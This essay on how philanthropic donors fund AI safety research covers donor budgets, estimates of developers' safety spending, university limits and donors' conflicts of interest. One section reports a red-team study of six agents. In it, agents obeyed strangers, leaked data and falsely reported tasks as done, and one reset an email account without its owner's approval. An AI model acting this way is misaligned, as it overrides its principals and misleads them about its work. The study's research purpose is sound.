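Charitable donors don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can pay for questions that governments and companies pass over. They also have far more money for AI safety than two years ago. The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* covers its grants for technical safety research, security and bringing new people into the field. In August 2026 alone, the organization committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

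| Donor | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | Over $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
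| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving's figures are its own, while the others are rough estimates from public statements. All the figures add up to just under $500 million for 2025 and about $1.75 billion for 2026. Some money may be counted twice because donors also give through one another, and recipients will spend some of the 2026 money over two or three years. The Cooperative AI Foundation is much smaller. It started with a $15 million commitment, and its joint funding call with Google DeepMind and others is worth up to $10 million.

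Developers don't publish safety budgets, but Anthropic has released enough for a crude estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that safety used an estimated 6% of research computing in one week. If research and development made up half of all costs, and safety accounted for 6% of that half, Anthropic would spend about $1.8 billion a year on safety. For OpenAI, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of $34 billion in costs in 2025, which on the same assumptions would mean about $1 billion for safety.

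Either result could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The half is a guess, the 6% covers computing but not salaries, and OpenAI may spend a different share. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as safety work, and it would expect such figures to change if developers coordinated a slowdown, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Judging by staff numbers, most of the money probably goes on computing. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if that meant 400 people at $1 million each, they would cost only $400 million a year.

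All the donors together therefore probably spend about as much as one or two large developers. That could pay for research on the neglected questions many times over, if the donors chose to fund it.

### What the donors ask for

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published its main call for technical research, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas, including ways around a model's safeguards, models that hide bad behaviour, and interpretability. A researcher could study nearly all of these areas with a single model, and the same is true of Anthropic's list of recommended research from that year.

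Newer calls for proposals are broader. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call in which Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on how advanced AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call covered research and policy but excluded projects to build new AI tools for health. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations, because "there are critical, basic problems that no one owns". It points out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI until recently had nothing similar.

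The table sets donors' money and university research against the six cases.

| Case | Money from donors | Research at universities |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from different companies | Up to $10 million, shared with a developer and a government agency | Peer preservation; *Agents of Chaos* |
| Harm to another company | Over $70 million over two years for all of Redwood Research's work, which included the Hugging Face investigation | Little |
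| Many systems failing alike | Part of the funding for three of the four main studies, but no dedicated call | Most of the research |
| Dangers in competitors' models | $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, mostly to measure abilities and economic effects | Some comparisons of several developers' models |
| Effects on users and society | $10–30 million, mainly for effects in poorer countries | Trials of persuasion and emotional dependence |
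| Safer designs and agreements to slow down | Up to $160 million for Resolution; a grant round for secure hardware | Theory, proof languages and surveys of verification methods |

Every row has at least one entry, whereas the government agendas left some rows empty. But the amounts of money vary widely. Resolution's grant is up to 16 times the size of the whole joint call on agents with different principals, and nobody has set money aside for correlated failure.

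### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

University researchers can also study live agents without much money or any special access. In February 2026, a team based mainly at Northeastern University in Boston tested six of them for *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to tools, a memory and messaging services. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own rented virtual computer, where it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. The agents could also talk to their owners, other people and one another by email and on Discord, a chat service.

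Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to trick or break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, gave away sensitive information, and let their computing use run out of control. Unsafe behavior spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

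In one test, a researcher named Natalie gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account. It checked with her twice, then reset the account and lost access to its own mail. It never asked its owner, and it did not properly verify that the secret was gone.

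A developer's usual tests would probably miss this, because they tend to be designed for an agent with one user to obey. Responsibility would also be hard to assign. Moonshot AI made the model, volunteers maintain OpenClaw, and the researchers had given the agent unusually wide powers, so each could have blamed the others if the lost emails had belonged to a real business.

The study has serious limits, most of which Shapira and colleagues state. They looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often failures occur. They ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely worked independently even when told to. Each chat server also used only one model, so the study provides little evidence about how a Claude agent and a Kimi agent would treat each other.

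### What universities lack

Measuring how often agents fail takes more computing power than finding one example. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each run also costs more with groups of agents, like those Paliskara and colleagues tested.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The plans for Horizon, a new academic supercomputer in Texas, included about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for scientists in many fields to share. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy about 400,000 chips of the same generation for one data centre serving OpenAI.

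Universities also study models that are already public and often old. Anthropic has released at least three newer versions of Opus since the one studied in *Agents of Chaos*. Academics couldn't have studied the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never sold it.

Usage data is even harder to get. Universities can sometimes obtain it by working with a developer, but Strauss and colleagues write that such partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. Academics who accept those terms can answer questions that outsiders can't, but only questions whose answers the company is willing to have published.

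Companies can also draw researchers away from universities with higher pay. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. The offer was extreme and had nothing to do with safety, but a university can't match even a small fraction of it. A study that depends on one doctoral student may end when the student leaves. Some people also return to universities, as Strauss and colleagues note, and they bring knowledge of how the companies work.

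### Whether academics choose these questions

More computing power and data would help only if academics wanted to use them on neglected questions. In the paper count by Strauss and colleagues, safety made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'. Universities still produced more safety papers, roughly 430 against 240, because they published many more papers overall. But freedom to choose a subject evidently doesn't lead professors to study safety more often than interest in their products leads companies to.

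The subjects within the count are more encouraging.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies come closest to matching universities in research on errors, which customers notice at once. Universities are furthest ahead in research on particular uses of AI, such as medicine. This pattern fits the argument from incentives, but the numbers are small and many of the papers on medicine and finance aren't about safety.

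Academics build their careers on publications, preferably ones that others cite. Company papers in the count received an average of 78 citations, against 22 for university papers, so a young researcher who wants to be noticed has reason to work on whatever the companies have made popular. A doctoral student also can't easily wait eight years for a result. Correlated failure suits academics well, because they can prove theorems about it and measure it with public data. Following chatbot users for years, or keeping a register of incidents, is much less rewarding.

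### Company money in universities

Many academics who study AI have taken money from the companies that build it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer scientists at four leading universities and found that, of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed what anyone studied, because companies may fund people who already work on subjects the companies like.

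The evidence from other fields is stronger. In a 2018 article in the American Journal of Public Health, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of industry funding in areas such as medicine, food and tobacco. They found that companies tended to support research on products and processes they could sell, which could draw attention away from questions that mattered more for public health. No comparable study seems to exist for AI safety. Such a study could compare what academics published before and after they first received an AI developer's money, using similar colleagues who never received any as a control group.

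The joint call on agents limits Google DeepMind's influence over academics, because Schmidt Sciences handles the applications. But the Cooperative AI Foundation says that whichever funder pays for a project may add its own conditions to the grant. If Google DeepMind paid for a study of how its agents treat customers of other companies, it would be important to publish those conditions so that readers could judge how much influence the company had.

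Schmidt Sciences has other rules that affect what academics can study. It does not fund research aimed at advocating particular policies. It pays in yearly instalments that depend on progress, and limits university overheads, such as buildings and administration, to 10%. Yearly instalments suit a series of short experiments better than a long study whose results arrive at the end.

### Paying for what would not happen anyway

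Donors can avoid some of these problems by choosing projects that no company would fund. If a donor pays for a study that a developer was about to run, the developer saves money but the public gains little.

Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because such research has both a public benefit and "for-profit value". A donor who funds similar research elsewhere should therefore ask whether Anthropic would have done that work within the year anyway.

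Suppose two projects would each prevent $100 million of harm if they succeeded. The first makes chatbots harder to trick. It has an 80% chance of success, but there is also an 80% chance that a developer would do the same work anyway. A donor who funds it can expect to prevent 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $16 million of harm. The second studies how agents from different companies cheat one another, and there is only a 10% chance that a developer would do it anyway. At the same cost, the second is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 18%.

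Critics of the argument challenge that condition. A question may be neglected because capable people looked at it and saw no way to make progress. How to specify safety for a general assistant may be one such question. If the second project had a 5% chance of success, the donor would do better to fund the first, even though a developer would probably have paid for it.

Knowing why a question has been neglected helps a donor judge whether it is too hard to answer. Companies may ignore a question because they wouldn't have to pay for the harm, and that is no evidence that it is hard. It is better evidence of difficulty when universities and governments with no such motive have also tried the question and given up. Correlated failure can clearly be studied, since small academic teams got clear results as soon as they looked. For questions nobody has tried, a donor can pay for a small pilot before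 committing millions.

A grant can also stop making a difference once developers would fund the work themselves. Donors made a clear difference when they paid for Redwood Research's early work on control, which limits the damage a misbehaving model can do. Developers have since taken an interest, so some of what Redwood does with its new $70 million may resemble work they would now pay for. But a developer's own control research can't replace an outside team that can investigate a developer, as Redwood did after the attack on Hugging Face. Grants for work on preventing such attacks probably make less difference now too, because OpenAI has to worry about lawsuits.

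More money does not automatically lead to more research. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is its staff's time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If a grant for one neglected question is used to hire the only three people studying another, the second question is left with no researchers. When researchers are this scarce, training new ones may add more than giving an established team another large grant.

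### Donors whose money comes from AI

Much of the money donors expect to give away will come from the companies whose work they want examined. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, discussed this in September with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If Anthropic and OpenAI went public and the new donors gave away a tenth of their wealth each year, their giving would total about $40 billion annually, or four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation gives. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on how highly investors valued them.

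Anthropic listed on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. If the price halved before the founders donated, the promised shares would be worth $56 billion. Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health and animal welfare. But even 2% of $56 billion would exceed what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined.

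A serious accident might push AI shares down, so donors who hold them would have less to give just when more people wanted research into what had gone wrong.

Donors who hold shares in AI companies also have a conflict of interest. If a donor holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for a study that lowers the share price by 1%, those shares lose $10 million in value, as much as the whole joint call on agents. The donor may fund the study anyway, but the conflict is strongest for the subjects that companies avoid, such as which developer is more dangerous, whether AI companies have too much power, and how to enforce a slowdown.

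Most of the large donors have such ties. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were early investors in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences is funded by a fortune made at Google. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. This removes the most obvious motive, but if the nonprofit kept the shares, the amount it can give still depends on Anthropic's value.

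Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over $200 million of the money it directed that year, roughly a fifth, came from donors other than the couple's foundation. A wider group of donors would normally make a funder more independent, but it may not here if the new donors are mostly Anthropic employees. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of the company's executives, though Berger said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

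Its grants so far don't settle whether it is independent of Anthropic. Redwood helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so supporting Redwood is a weak test. The Resolution grant is better evidence, because that organisation stayed outside the companies partly so that it could raise the alarm. The best evidence would be a large grant for work that could cost Anthropic money, such as a public ranking of how well each developer monitors its agents.

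Funds owned by AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it will own outright. The company says the fund might address the effects of AI on jobs, for example, and it has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing those effects. This work is an exception to the rule that developers study only their own models, but a fund owned by Anthropic is unlikely to sponsor research that might show Anthropic should grow more slowly.

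Some critics object to rich people making such choices at all. In July, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* brought Berger together with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. In his book *Just Giving*, Reich argues that large foundations exercise public power without having to answer to voters, and that the public partly pays for this through tax breaks. He also thinks foundations can justify their existence by funding long, risky experiments that markets and governments avoid. Berger defends philanthropy on similar grounds, as a way to support causes that have neither majority support nor paying customers.

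Donors who hold shares in AI companies could reduce their dependence on those companies by selling the shares early and holding a broad mix of investments. They could also give a research institute ten years of funding upfront, which would be about $200 million for an institute that costs $20 million a year to run. The institute could then publish a finding that hurt AI share prices without risking its next grant.
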